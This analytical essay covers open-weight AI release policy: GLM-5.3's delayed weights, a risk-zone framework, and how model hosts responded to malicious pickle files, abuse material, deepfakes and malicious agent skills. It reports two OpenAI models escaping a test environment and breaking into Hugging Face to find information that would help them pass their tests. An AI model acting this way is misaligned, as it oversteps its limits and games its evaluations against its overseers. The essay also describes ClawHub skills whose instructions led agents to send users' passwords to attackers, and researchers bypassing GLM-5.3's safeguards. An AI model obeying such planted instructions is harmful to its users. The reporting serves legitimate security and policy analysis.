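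Two weeks is enough time to test a model and warn defenders, but not to fix many of the flaws found. Z.ai said its GLM models had discovered more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Maintainers already had a growing backlog of flaws reported by Anthropic. In the model card, Z.ai did not describe what its partners found or say whether it changed anything as a result.

Defenders can still benefit from early access, and also from the weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after safeguards had prevented leading American models from helping. A longer delay in releasing GLM-5.3 would have postponed that kind of use too.

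Accounts differ on whether Z.ai intended GLM-5.3 to be able to hack. The company's model card calls the ability "emergent", which suggests a side effect of general training in software work. But Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. If so, Z.ai could have limited the ability earlier and more effectively by leaving out that practice.

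### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published general rules for such decisions. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards. The developer may publish the weights with ordinary documentation and follow reports of problems.
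- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with additional protection. The developer should restrict access or release the model in stages.
- **Red:** The model has crossed a line for unacceptable danger, for example in biological or cyber attacks. The developer should suspend or postpone the release and reassess the model.

An open-weight model should enter a higher zone at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Tse and colleagues give two main reasons. The developer cannot supervise how people use the weights, and a single release reaches everyone from casual users to well-funded attackers. One skilled team can also remove a model's safeguards and share the result with people who could not have done it themselves. Developers should therefore judge a model by what a capable attacker could turn it into.

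The framework does not specify how much lower the limits should be. Under it, developers weigh four factors together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification and how well society could withstand the harm. This approach is reasonable when evidence is scarce, but two developers could place the same model in different zones, and a developer eager to release a model has an incentive to choose the green zone.

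Tse and colleagues also tie the amount of testing to marginal risk. A model more capable than the best hosted ones needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified checks. This can be hard to apply when a model ranks differently on different tests. GLM-5.3 scored slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 on finding flaws, at 84.5% against 83.8%, but well below it on ExploitBench, at 54.4% against 78.0%.

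Another difficulty with the yellow zone is that restrictions on a hosted model stop protecting people once the developer publishes the weights. A developer who moves from restricted access to full release therefore needs a reason to think the risk has fallen, or the delay will only have postponed the danger. Testing might show that the model is less dangerous than it seemed, or defenders might have repaired the flaws it can find. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but they do not explain which of these conditions it met. Z.ai helped write the framework, so the example is also a company's assessment of its own decision.

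The framework leaves out loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. Open release may not make such behaviour more likely, but a developer cannot withdraw a misbehaving open-weight model the way OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which was hosted.

### How common these steps are, and what prompted them

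At least three developers of prominent open-weight models (OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Z.ai) have published accounts of steps like these. OpenAI and Thinking Machines describe testing deliberately modified versions of their models. Z.ai delayed the release of its weights, citing a safety reason. Thinking Machines held back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

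These cases do not establish a norm. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks for advanced AI by November 2025, but the count includes developers that do not publish weights, and a company may not follow its own framework. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own framework. The French developer Mistral had published rules for screening users' requests but no tests of dangerous abilities. Practice may have improved since that July 2025 survey.

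It is also hard to tell how much developers filter their data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. These details matter because a developer that reports filtering a subject may have removed half the material on it or all of it.

| Step | Reason the developer gave | Other possible influence |
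|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests a modified gpt-oss, 2025 | A forecast that attackers could raise the model's abilities after release | European rules |
| Thinking Machines tests a modified Inkling, 2026 | A forecast that stronger open models could help attackers | Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos that April |
| Z.ai delays GLM-5.3's weights, 2026 | Its own test results | Publicity, and possible American regulation |
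| Concordia AI and Z.ai publish their framework, 2026 | The speed of open-weight releases and the lack of standards for them | Calls for such rules by Chinese and international bodies |

Forecasts and test results explain these steps better than past losses do. A few days before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. People had already used modified open-weight image models to do serious harm, as these had become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. But the tests of gpt-oss, Inkling and GLM-5.3 were mainly about biological and cyber attacks, so that harm is unlikely to have prompted them.

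Regulation probably played a smaller part. The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, shortly before gpt-oss came out. OpenAI had introduced its system of danger levels in 2023, so its testing did not originate with the code, though the code may have encouraged other developers. Axios reported in August 2026 that the US government appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, which gave Z.ai a reason to look responsible.

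None of the three developers cites demand from a customer. Commercial motives are still plausible, because announcing that a model is too capable to publish immediately also advertises it. KrASIA describes GLM-5.3's security skills as a new selling point. A short delay can therefore benefit a developer, just as an audit can raise the price of a DeFi project's token. But a developer that withheld the weights permanently would lose the users who want to run the model themselves.

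These early safeguards have not yet been tested in the hardest case, when the results are bad and a competitor is about to release a similar model. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Z.ai all published the weights of the models they had examined, so their decisions do not show what any of them would do in that case.

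## What model-hosting platforms changed, and when

Most people download published model weights from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face or Civitai, which specializes in image models. These platforms have changed their rules several times since 2022, partly because of an attack on their users.

### What a host controls

A host decides who may upload and how search results are ranked. It can scan new files and warn users about them. It can also remove a model or gate it, requiring users to accept terms or request approval before downloading. Removing a model's weights only prevents new downloads from that site. Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, which are small web applications that run on its own servers, because nobody can use an application there once it is shut down.

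Removal can still make a model much less accessible, as Casper and colleagues note, probably because many people won't search for it elsewhere.

Hugging Face removes few models that have been modified to stop refusing requests. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as modified this way in July 2026. Its policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model that never refuses need not be designed for either. In early October, Hugging Face took down a modified GLM-5.3 whose name advertised offensive hacking, but another by the same creator remained available to anyone who accepted its terms. Hugging Face did not explain the difference. If it removed the first model because of its name, creators could avoid removal by choosing less explicit names.

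Some users make copies before a host can act. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on the PyTorch Korea forum, describes a members' archive that uses BitTorrent, a system in which people download files from each other instead of from a central server. On 30 November 2026 the archive listed 33 items, including 23 models with their refusals removed. All the original repositories were still on Hugging Face the next day. A similar service, Pirate Face, advertises torrents "that can never be taken down". This is an exaggeration, because a torrent works only while somebody shares the file, but somebody will probably always share a popular model.

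### Safetensors

Opening a model file used to be risky in itself. Most developers saved models with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. The computer follows those instructions when it opens the file, including any that an attacker has added. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) trace public warnings about this back to 2011.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains a short index and the model's numbers, but no instructions to run. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* explains that security specialists knew about the danger of pickle but most machine-learning developers did not. It cites no attack as the reason for the new format. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says the risk was acceptable while the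 field was young, but would not be once model sharing became central to the field.

It is less clear whether safetensors came before the first malicious upload. *Models Are Codes* (2024) found 91 malicious models in three months of scanning a copy of Hugging Face, with publication dates from March 2022 to June 2024. The earliest date is six months before safetensors, and that model may be older still. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) explains that Hugging Face started recording creation dates in March 2022 and gave the same date to everything older. But someone could have added malicious code to an old repository later. Some of the early uploads may also have been harmless tests, since *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that many flagged models apparently came from a South Korean research network.

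None of these sources describes a major loss before September 2022, and the finds in *Models Are Codes* are concentrated in the first half of 2024. Safetensors therefore counts as a safeguard adopted before a major loss, though perhaps not before the first attempted attack.

The sponsors of safetensors, a file format for model weights, paid for an audit before making it the default. In March 2023, two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week reviewing the code. They found no flaw that would let a file run an attacker's program, but they found missing checks, which the developers added.

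Adoption of safetensors depended heavily on a tool that converts old files to the format. Anyone can ask the tool to convert a public model, and it then sends the owner a proposed change. Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that were created before safetensors and still active in 2024. Of the updates that added safetensors files, 95.7% came from the tool. But across Hugging Face, owners had accepted only 13.9% of its proposals and left 83.5% unanswered. Some owners worried that conversion would damage their models, and a few reported that it had.

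Of the owners who converted, 98.7% also kept the old file, so programs that open it remain exposed. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Models available only as pickle files were together downloaded more than 400 million times a month.

Safetensors spread much further than signing on Hugging Face, where users signed almost none of their changes. Signing gives a model's owner no immediate benefit, whereas safetensors files load faster. One developer in the conversion discussions said the change was more for speed than for precaution. Hugging Face also made its own software load safetensors files by default when they were available, which protected many users without any effort from them.

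For the remaining pickle files, Hugging Face relies on a scanner it developed with Microsoft. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that Hugging Face had flagged only 38% of files in unsafe formats. Most of these files are harmless, so 38% is not the share of attacks it caught. But Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past leading scanners, so a file that passes a scan may still be malicious.

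Safetensors also protects only the weights file. In May 2026 someone copied the description of an OpenAI model and added a separate script that stole users' data. Hive Security reports that the fake had more than 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although attackers can inflate such counts. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of 3.27 million repositories that November, which found five malicious models in another format, GGUF, with 2,428 downloads in total. Hugging Face disabled all five. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that another host, Ollama, still offered one of the files on 29 November.

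### LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, publishes datasets for training image models. LAION-5B is a list of billions of links to images, each with a caption, and developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other popular models. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. According to 404 Media, it identified 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organizations had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION immediately withdrew LAION-5B and an older dataset.

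The Stanford researchers had used hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The technique existed before the dataset, so LAION could in principle have arranged such a check before publishing, though it would have needed help from the child-protection organizations that hold the lists of fingerprints.

LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, after working with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Center for Child Protection and the Stanford group. It removed 2,236 links and kept 5.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. That is about one link in 2.5 million, so users lost almost none of the dataset. The eight months without an official version probably hindered researchers more.

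People who had already downloaded LAION-5B could compare their copy with the new version and delete the same links, but nobody could make them do so. The new version also didn't change models already trained on the old one, so withdrawing a dataset is a weak remedy once people have built models with it.

LAION acted in response to a discovery, not an attack on its users. It had an unusually strong reason to act quickly, because this material is illegal almost everywhere and no legitimate user wanted it.

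### Civitai's ban on real people

Civitai let users share models that generated likenesses of particular people. Most were adapters, small files that customize a larger image model. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 (15%) were made to reproduce a real person's likeness. Some depicted people with little public presence.

The danger of deepfake models was public knowledge in 2023. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) noted that Civitai already banned non-consensual sexual images of real people, but seemed to review a model in advance only if the uploader had labelled it as depicting a real person. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that the site had begun letting users offer rewards for new models, including models of specific people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025)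 found that such models increased sharply in August 2024, when the release of the image model Flux made convincing adapters easier to produce.

Civitai's payment processor had more influence than these warnings. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai first stopped users from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site still lost the ability to take card payments from 23 May 2025. On 22 May it announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the work had to be finished that week.

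404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Those laws may have influenced the payment companies too, and so may press coverage. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* had criticized Stripe, a payment company, for serving Civitai. But the deadline came from the payment negotiations, and the breadth of the ban, which covered even innocuous pictures of public figures, probably did too. A rule designed only to prevent sexual deepfakes could have been narrower, although Civitai's earlier, narrower rule had been easy to evade.

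Users soon uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found them still there more than a week after that report. According to 404 Media (2025), others moved to Tensor.Art, which also came under payment pressure and restricted depictions of celebrities in July as a result.

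The ban probably reduced access. Five thousand models is about 15% of the number in the earlier survey, so most of those models may not have reappeared on Hugging Face. However, the two counts used different methods, and some models could have gone elsewhere.

### Add-ons for AI agents

AI agents can use add-ons called skills, which are folders of written instructions and sometimes programs. An agent usually follows a skill's instructions with its user's permissions, so a malicious skill can include instructions to send the user's passwords to an attacker. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became very popular in early 2026, and its users shared skills through a registry named ClawHub. Publishing a skill there required one text file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). ClawHub did not scan uploads, although package registries such as npm had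 been dealing with malicious uploads for years.

On 1 February, the security company Koi Security disclosed a coordinated attack. It first counted 341 malicious skills, and by 5 February another group had traced at least 1,184 to twelve accounts. The skills stole passwords, the keys to online services and cryptocurrency wallets. According to *SoK: Agentic Skills* (2026), OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, scan published skills and rescan them daily. OpenClaw warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet".

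That warning was accurate. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listed skills in March to 65,175 in June, a net gain of about 350 a day, which is a lot for people to review by hand. Three scanners covered nearly all of the skills but disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 that all three had rated. Two specialists also judged a sample of 180 skills for the study. The individual scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the specialists thought needed human review, which included risky skills as well as malicious ones.

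Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, report better results on skills that were clearly either malicious or harmless. The best detector in use at any registry missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. The false warnings are the bigger problem because few skills are malicious. An earlier study that they cite confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. A detector with those error rates would catch about 149 of the 157 but also flag about 17,500 harmless skills, so fewer than one warning in 100 would be correct. Real rates may differ because many test cases were artificial, but people who see that many false warnings will learn to ignore them.

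Yang and colleagues list two other registries that, unlike ClawHub, still ran no scanner, including SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files. An attacker rejected by ClawHub could try one of these instead.

### Which pressure worked

| | Safetensors | LAION-5B | Civitai | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control available | September 2022 | Before the dataset | From the start | Before the registry |
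| Warning given | 2011, about pickle | December 2023 | By 2023 | Years of attacks on package registries |
| Loss or discovery | No major loss by 2022 | December 2023 | Gradual, visible by 2023 | Early 2026 |
| Control adopted | From 2022 | Withdrawn at once, cleaned by August 2024 | May 2025 | Soon after the attack |
| Control enforced | No, pickle files remained common | Only in the official version | May 2025, on Civitai | Most listings scanned by June 2026 |
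| Main source of pressure | Hugging Face's own concern | Researchers | Payment companies | An attack on users |

LAION and ClawHub responded quickly to bad news. Civitai waited about 18 months after clear public warnings, then changed its rules within days of losing card payments. A likely explanation is who was harmed. The people harmed through ClawHub were its own users, whom it needed to keep. The people depicted on Civitai were mostly not its customers, and many of its customers wanted the models. The harm fell on others until the payment companies made it costly for Civitai too. The same problem arises when a DeFi team ignores its depositors' losses.

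Payment companies can also affect several hosts at once, as Tensor.Art's restrictions show, whereas if one host acts alone, the material may move to a competitor. But payment companies aren't accountable to anyone for the rules they impose, and they have little influence over a service that doesn't need their business, such as a free torrent archive.

Journalists, researchers and legislators have been pressing Hugging Face over sexual deepfakes, without comparable results. In June 2026 AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* tested image-editing Spaces, which run on Hugging Face's servers and which the company could shut down, and found that only 3% showed any sign of checking what they produced. Senator Margaret Hassan (2026) wrote to the company in July to ask how victims could report such tools. By then, the European Parliament had approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make these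 images or lack reasonable safeguards against them. According to AI Forensics, the ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026. It would give Hugging Face a legal reason to check its Spaces, whether or not its users ask it to.

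## Whether the record of finance and software carries over to open-weight AI

Model hosts have changed their rules after attacks, research findings and pressure from payment companies. Developers of open-weight models have taken precautions too, but none has yet had to respond to a major loss that investigators traced to its weights. People who expect these developers to wait for such a loss usually argue by analogy:

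1. Permissionless communities adopt strong controls only after a visible loss.
2. Developers of open-weight models have similar reasons to wait.
3. Strong safeguards for open-weight models will therefore come only after a major loss.

In this argument, a safeguard is strong if it requires the developer to give up something it wants, as withholding a finished model's weights for many months would. Extra testing before release, which several developers already do, does not meet this standard.

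The premise about permissionless communities is too broad. OpenSSH and Go added protection before a major loss because a small team could do so without disrupting users. The record supports a narrower claim, that controls which burden existing users or give somebody new powers tend to follow losses. Withholding weights burdens existing users, so the narrower claim still supports the conclusion.

The incentive to delay safety controls mostly carries over to open-weight AI. A developer that withholds a model bears the full cost of doing so, but would suffer only part of the harm that releasing it could cause. The risk must therefore be higher to justify withholding the model for the developer than for society, as with a DeFi team that ignores its users' losses. Even if the developer withholds its model, a competitor may publish a similar one. Delay is even more likely than in DeFi because many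 people who download models want fewer restrictions, whereas depositors may want a pause to protect their own money.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumptions that people will recognize the loss when it happens and that they can still do something about it. Both assumptions are more likely to hold for DeFi than for AI.

### Tracing harm to a download

A DeFi theft appears on a public ledger within minutes, with a time and an amount that anyone can convert into dollars. These records allowed Elem and Talmon to list 705 incidents. Nobody could compile a similar list of misuse of downloaded models, because a model running on a private machine leaves no public record. Tse and colleagues note that developers can neither observe misuse of published weights nor trace it to a source.

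To blame a loss on open release, an investigator has to show that the attacker used AI, identify the model, and establish that the attacker ran downloaded weights rather than the developer's online service. The investigator must also show that the attack would have failed or done less damage without those weights. Even the simplest of these points can be hard to establish. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a database of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, but warns that it may be unclear whether to attribute an incident to the AI system or its user.

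A pandemic would be harder still to trace. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that favours halting frontier AI development, notes that scientists have not settled the origin of COVID-19, and that a pathogen designed with AI might show no sign of AI's involvement. A company that hosts a model could at least search its records for suspicious requests.

### What investigators have found

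The clearest case of serious harm is the synthetic child sexual abuse material that Bengio and colleagues link to modified open-weight image models. The link is strong for this category of harm as a whole. But the harm grew gradually and affected people outside the open-weight community, and it did not lead language model developers to withhold their weights.

The evidence on hacking is weaker. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained detailed records of one hacker's work because the hacker's AI agent had accidentally exposed them online. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent, which used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found 25,209 Chinese servers running the program n8n, probed about 40 and identified three with vulnerable versions. It could not break into any of the three because it found no upload form that worked without a login. The hacker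 did steal data from three organizations and run commands on 11 other systems, but did so manually.

The agent also used DeepSeek's own online service, so DeepSeek could in principle have closed the account. OpenAI closed an account that it believed was linked to the campaign. The case is therefore evidence of weak safeguards on a hosted model, but it is little evidence about the danger of publishing weights.

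In August 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated hackers had more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, TeamT5 had logs showing that hackers used DeepSeek's model throughout some operations, but it could not always identify which model they used. Some Chinese hackers also used Claude Code and ChatGPT. TeamT5's figure compares attacks before and after the hackers adopted AI, without a comparison group of similar hackers who did not use it, so it does not show that AI caused the increase. Yet the OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the hackers doubled their attacks "by integrating" DeepSeek, an example of how people can blame open-weight models too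 readily as well as too slowly.

Experiments provide better evidence of what attackers could do. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, publishes the code of security fixes before users receive them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to build attacks from those fixes. The model built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer in all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers, from Epoch AI, had spent more than $100,000 on the project. Similar attacks on Chrome failed. Nobody was harmed, and a real attacker would have had to get people to visit the page.

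GLM-5.3's safeguards would do little to stop such an attacker. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed these safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But the exact rate hardly matters for a downloaded copy, because its owner can remove the refusals altogether.

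Despite these abilities, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, stands by most of his earlier argument that the warnings were exaggerated. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he had seen little public evidence that much had changed. He became more nervous in October, after a run of serious software flaws, and admits he is not a security expert.

This lack of evidence is more reassuring if serious misuse would usually come to light. Someone might start out thinking it 50% likely that criminals are causing serious harm with GLM-5.3. Finding nothing should lower that estimate to 44% if investigators would have traced such harm by now in one case out of five, and to 17% if they would have traced it in four out of five. The lower detection rate seems closer to the truth for downloaded models.

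### Harm to outsiders, and copies that last

In DeFi, most losses fall on people who chose to deposit money, whereas the victims of a downloaded model may never have used one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who placed most responsibility on leading developers and those who govern AI, but considered users and the public broadly vulnerable. Outsiders cannot protect themselves by leaving, as depositors can, but they can sue, lobby legislators or press companies that developers depend on, such as the payment companies that put pressure on Civitai. A strong safeguard may therefore come from outside the community, even if developers never want it.

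Damage from open-weight AI is also much harder to limit afterwards. Ethereum's fork, Balancer's pause and Arbitrum's freeze all saved money after a theft had begun, but nothing comparable works on downloaded weights. In hacking, the danger from an old model may decline as defenders repair the flaws it can find, but information that helps someone make a biological weapon could remain dangerous for much longer.

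An example with invented figures shows how permanent copies change the decision to wait. A model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for five years. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would also cause harm worth 80 a year. A year of either testing or public use would reveal whether it is dangerous.

| Decision | Expected value if the developer could withdraw the weights | Expected value if copies are permanent |
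|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 38 | 10 |
| Test for a year, then publish only if safe | 36 | 36 |

If the developer could withdraw the weights, publishing immediately would be slightly better than testing first, because a dangerous model would do only one year of harm. If copies are permanent, testing first is much better, even though the benefits of immediate release still outweigh the expected harm. The delay helps only if it produces information. If the developer waited a year, learned nothing and published anyway, the expected value would be 8, less than if it had published at once.

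### Whether a few developers can agree

Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, while thousands of projects build DeFi protocols and software packages. A small group can more easily negotiate an agreement not to publish model weights, and its members can check whether anyone has broken it, because publication is public. A single company can also quickly change a rule for many others, as LayerZero did.

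But LayerZero could act alone, whereas withholding dangerous weights works only if every developer with a similar model also withholds theirs. If three developers each have a 90% chance of holding back and decide independently, there is a 73% chance that all three will. With ten developers, the chance is 35%. An agreement could improve those odds, but Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

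If a closed model reveals a new danger, open-weight developers may also have only about half a year to reach an agreement before one of them can publish a similar model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 has the hacking ability that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025.

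Several leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so an agreement would probably need Beijing's support. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face incident*, it is unclear how concerned the government is about AI hacking. The article cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects China to take meaningful action only once it sees AI safety as a domestic priority.

### Would a warning shot lead to the right response?

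In debates about AI, a "warning shot" is an incident that alerts people to a much larger danger while there is still time to act. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, such an incident must be vivid, sudden and surprising to work, and people must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development. Someone should also have a policy ready. Cyberattacks may not meet these conditions because they worsen gradually and people get used to them. They may also persuade governments to buy more AI for defence.

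The essay counts a warning shot as successful only if the response helps to prevent human extinction, which is a demanding standard. Getting developers to test modified versions of their models might take much less public anger. Still, severity alone does not determine the response. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments agreed on two treaties within five months. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating, but internationally it led only to a non-binding plan.

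*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence and finds that a warning shot could speed it up. Suppose a disaster would cause damage *D*, and a developer thinks it would avoid the disaster with probability *p* if it finished first, while its rival would do so with probability *q*. The expected damage is (1 − *p*) × *D* if the developer wins and (1 − *q*) × *D* if the rival does, so winning reduces it by (*p* − *q*) × *D*. If the developer trusts itself more than its rival, a warning that raises its estimate of *D* gives it more reason to hurry. The model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which is a poor fit for developers who give their weights away. It also allows for a shock severe enough to bring in liability rules that change these incentives.

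An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to predict which lesson people will draw. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that they were looking for information that would help them pass their tests. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that fifteen state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, but adds that similar incidents over the previous nine months were just as alarming.

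Neither OpenAI model had open weights, but the model that Hugging Face used to investigate did. Closed models had refused to help. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The incident could therefore justify tighter control of AI in general or wider access to open weights.

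Campaigners for AI safety disagree about how much such events would help them. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, calls it a fantasy that a disaster will bring them easy support. *Warning shots*, by contrast, argues that people care about the danger but aren't paying attention, so even an event that does little harm can change opinion, as can a public statement by experts. If that is right, strong safeguards might be adopted without a major loss.

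### The case for waiting

Waiting for evidence can also be the better policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which waiting may leave society exposed, while acting too early may entrench measures that don't work. An early ban on open models capable of hacking could have deprived Hugging Face of the one that helped it and made everyone more dependent on a few companies.

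Control over which weights people may download centralises power, much as an admin key does. Whoever has that control could favour their own products or refuse models to people they dislike. A government could also keep it long after the danger had passed.

Forecasts of disaster are a weak basis for granting such power. The survey's panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 85%. They overlap, so the survey implies a lower figure, but the result is still a reason to suspect that the experts overestimated some of the risks.

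Lambert's confidence that people will cope, if imperfectly, is most convincing for hacking, where harm tends to come in many small steps and defenders can fix flaws as they learn of them. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because the first clear evidence of harm could be a catastrophe. Developers can answer some of the objections by keeping early controls narrow and temporary. For example, they could offer the public a hosted version while they test the weights, and set a date for deciding whether to publish them.

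### European and Chinese rules

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 without waiting for a major loss from open weights. The Act exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not they publish the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who significantly changes a model can also take on a provider's duties. The Act does not generally forbid publishing weights. Its reporting rule covers only part of the harm, because a developer can report only the incidents it hears about.

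China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. According to Tse and colleagues, a national standards committee calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared safety rules and specify prohibited uses. Such prohibitions are hard to enforce when people run models on their own machines. A government that required a licence for each new release could stop a dangerous one before anyone downloaded it.

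### Four predictions

If the narrower version of the analogy is right, precautions that are easy to adopt should spread before a major loss, and burdensome ones only after it. The predictions below test this and the claims about timing and tracing. "Leading developers" are the five whose open-weight models score highest on Epoch AI's general index of ability on the date given.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
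|---|---|
| By 30 June 2027, no public investigation will have traced a loss of $100 million or more to a model that an attacker ran from downloaded weights. | An investigation does so with recovered files or logs. |
| By 30 September 2027, an open-weight model will match the best closed model of November 2026 on Epoch AI's hacking index. | None does. |
| By 31 December 2027, at least three leading developers will have published danger tests of a deliberately modified model. | Two or fewer have. |
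| By 31 December 2027, no leading developer will have withheld a finished model's weights for six months because of its own danger tests, unless investigators have already traced a major loss to open weights. | One does so without such a loss. |

The prediction about withholding weights is the most direct test of the argument, but also the easiest to misjudge, because a developer may keep a model private to make money and give safety as the reason. A delay in release should count against the prediction only if the developer publishes test results that would justify the delay.
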